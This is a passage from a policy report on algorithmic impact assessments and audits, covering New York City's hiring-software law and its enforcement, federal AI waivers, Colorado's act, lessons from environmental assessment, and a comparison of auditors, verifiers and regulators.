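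The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, explains that a company could avoid the law by saying it gives a few other factors equal weight. Outsiders cannot easily check such a claim. If 10% of the 267 employers used software covered by the law, about half of those had posted an audit, but if 50% used it, only about one in ten had. The researchers call it "null compliance" when a missing audit may or may not be a violation.

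The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of these tools fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a poor ratio risks a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single violation. The public may therefore have seen mostly the favourable audits, even though publication is compulsory.

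The audits may not be comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their software, so they and their auditors usually can't see how it works inside.

### What the city did with its powers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and at first it relied on complaints. This was a poor choice, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight a manager gave its score.

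In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had also failed to consult the city's technology office.

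The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, written procedures, and interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement, because the department now has more money and staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The warning concerns the department's work in general, so hiring software may not be a priority.

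New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. But the city has been slower to impose duties on itself. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that another state audit had found that the city's risk assessments of its own AI were still voluntary or consultative.

The hiring law did change at least one decision. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such software elsewhere but complied by choosing not to use it for jobs in New York City. Nobody knows whether applicants were better off, because the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

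### Federal waivers and Colorado's act

The US federal government assesses its own systems under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

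The assessment must cover the system's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it. An agency that cannot meet the requirements is supposed to stop using the system, a much stronger rule than New York City's.

However, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the White House Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. A single agency can therefore run a system, assess it and excuse itself from part of the assessment, with the White House as the main outside check. The summaries are still useful because a journalist could notice if one agency issued far more waivers than the others.

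Colorado tried to extend assessment to private companies. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, required deployers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment, housing and lending to assess them every year and after substantial changes. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed the February 2026 start date before any company had to complete an assessment, and the EU has similarly postponed its requirement to assess effects on rights.

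### What environmental assessment has changed

Environmental assessment has been in use for more than fifty years, but American law gives it little direct power over projects. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act is essentially procedural. An agency must study the damage a project would do, but it can still approve the project.

Assessment can still work indirectly. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, traced the influence of the agencies' environmental specialists partly to outside groups that could sue. The agencies found it harder to ignore a specialist who warned of a lawsuit than one who warned only of damage to a river.

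The expense of a full study can also lead companies to change a project before they submit any plans. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen, whose argument Selbst summarises, pointed out that a project can qualify for a much shorter study if it adopts protections that officials have already accepted elsewhere. A company might therefore move a road away from a wetland. Researchers who counted only the changes made during full studies would miss these earlier changes, though it would be wrong to assume that they happen often.

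The evidence on social impact assessment, a related field that studies how projects affect people, is less encouraging. In a 2012 review that Selbst quotes, the specialists Ana Maria Esteves, Daniel Franks and Frank Vanclay wrote that people expect these assessments to decide whether a project is acceptable, but that the assessments often fall short. According to the review, people see them at best as a way to make small improvements, and at worst as a feeble attempt to make the project look legitimate. This is the specialists' judgement rather than a measurement, but they had little reason to be unfair to their own profession.

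### AI systems that changed

Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check after its bias tests is the clearest case of an assessment stopping an AI system. The employer that kept its hiring software out of New York City is a smaller example, since it acted because of an audit law rather than an audit.

Other systems have changed without a formal assessment. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026) reports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it only with written warnings about its limitations, and not as the deciding factor in a sentence. Several places have restricted or withdrawn similar tools after criticism. The pressure in these cases came from a court case, journalists and researchers, so a government that wants to change how officials use AI should protect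 legal challenges, journalism and research even if it also requires assessments.

These cases show that scrutiny can change a decision, but not how often assessment does so. The public tends to hear about cancelled projects. Companies seldom announce that they fixed a flaw, and they have even less reason to disclose one they found and ignored.

### Measuring the effect

Developers change their products all the time, so counting the changes that organisations make after an assessment does not show whether the assessment caused them. A better study would compare organisations that were required to do an assessment with similar ones that were not.

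Suppose 60 welfare offices are about to buy the same fraud software. A lottery selects 30 to complete a full impact assessment before launch, while the other 30 do only the usual tests and assess the software a year later. Each office records its plans at the start, including the score that will trigger an investigation and whether payments will stop. Reviewers who do not know which group an office is in then compare each office's plans with what it did.

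If 12 of the assessed offices and six of the others made an important change, the assessment might account for about six of the 12 changes. With so few offices, however, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need roughly 80 offices in each group to be likely to detect such an effect.

They should also count wrongful suspensions, late payments and successful appeals, because an office could change its plans without helping any claimants. Governments often introduce duties in stages, so leaving half the offices without an assessment at first would not be unusual, though some people will dislike it. A lottery would be a fair way to choose which offices go first.

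### Private auditors, licensed verifiers or a regulator

Three kinds of institution could take over some of the work from the organisation being assessed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose private auditors for the companies with the most advanced models in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The auditors would have access to confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety.

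The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. The second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information and more of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. Audits would cover some social effects, such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, but Brundage and colleagues concentrate on safety and security. Several of them work for organisations that test AI, so they may benefit if audits become common.

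Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss licensed expert bodies that would check whether a system meets set requirements. They object that current plans for such bodies focus mostly on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They want the bodies to examine particular uses as well, because a model may need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A finding would apply only to the version, setting and users that the body examined.

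American states have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026 California created an official status for verification organisations but does not require anyone to hire one. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, though only for catastrophic risks. Neither law would require anyone to check the welfare office's fraud score.

A public regulator is the third option. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong on accountability for medical devices that use AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025.

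| | Frontier AI auditors | Independent verification organisations | A regulator like the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Often the audited company, though Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently | A fund that separates paying for the work from doing it, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | Taxpayers, and manufacturers through fees |
| Who grants access | The developer, under agreed terms that protect its secrets | At present the developer; in future, rules set by law | The law, since a manufacturer must supply evidence to get authorisation |
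| Who can stop a release | The developer, unless a law or a customer requires a good result | The same, unless a regulator acts on the finding | The regulator, which can refuse authorisation and later order a recall |

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies that pay them can switch to a more lenient competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body with the power to discipline auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. New York City required employers to hire independent auditors, but the Comptroller was the first to check the auditors' work carefully.

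Access is a problem even when companies cooperate. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings are already threatening the evaluators' independence. A developer that can withdraw access at any time can use that power to end such disputes.

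Of the three, only the regulator can stop a release on its own authority. But the FDA authorises devices for stated medical purposes, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Regulators also need enough competent staff, as New York City discovered. Combining the institutions would therefore make sense. Licensed verifiers, paid from a common fund, would examine systems, and a regulator with guaranteed access to their full reports would decide what happens next. For the fraud score, the regulator could let the office use the software to sort cases but forbid it from stopping payments automatically.

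### The case against compulsory assessment

Requiring assessments could drive out small companies and so help the powerful ones that the rule was meant to restrain. Suppose a careful assessment costs €15,000, whatever it finds. That is 3% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check, but 30% of a €50,000 contract that a small software company hopes to win. A large competitor already has lawyers and a compliance department, and can spread their cost over hundreds of customers.

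Delay can hurt the people an assessment is meant to protect. In the earlier example of 100,000 benefit claims, the software saved claimants a net 138,000 days of waiting a year, so delaying it by six months would mean 69,000 more days of waiting. Environmental assessment is a discouraging precedent, since full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality.

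An assessment can also protect the organisation instead of the claimant. After a scandal, an office with a long assessment can say that it followed the proper procedure. If judges accept this, as Edelman found they did with employers' compliance offices, a claimant may be worse off than with no assessment at all. Writing the assessment also leaves staff less time to answer claimants' calls.

The objection about cost and delay is mostly an objection to assessing everything in the same depth. Full statements make up less than 1% of American environmental reviews, and about 95% of reviews concern types of action that agencies have already found to have no significant effect. AI rules could work the same way, with short checks for familiar uses and full studies for systems that can stop someone's income. The regulator would still have to check how organisations classify their systems, or organisations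 would use their discretion as New York City's employers have.

A rough calculation shows where a full assessment is worthwhile. If a wrongful suspension costs the claimant and the office a combined €500, a €15,000 assessment recovers its cost by preventing 30 of them. If only one assessment in five changes anything, that one has to prevent 150 to cover the cost of all five. That is plausible for software that flags 1,000 people a year, but very unlikely for a tool that makes 200 minor decisions.

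The number of people affected and the seriousness of the effect are better grounds for exempting a company than its number of employees. Colorado's act exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but a company with ten employees can write software that scores 100,000 claimants. Small developers and town councils could share assessments of common uses, and public funds could pay for part of the work.

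Delay is easier to limit if the office starts the assessment while still choosing a product and the regulator has a fixed period to object. But that period will sometimes end before the office has heard from enough claimants, so the regulator should be able to extend it for the most serious uses.

The objection about blame is harder to answer, because organisations that only want to comply will always prefer a tidy report to an expensive change. Lawmakers could at least state that a completed assessment is no defence against a claim for harm or discrimination. They could also require the office to list every serious risk it found, what it did about each, and who decided to accept any that remained. A claimant's lawyer could use the report to show that the office knew about a danger and did nothing. The office might respond by leaving the danger out of the report, so the regulator would also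 need to interview caseworkers and examine files.
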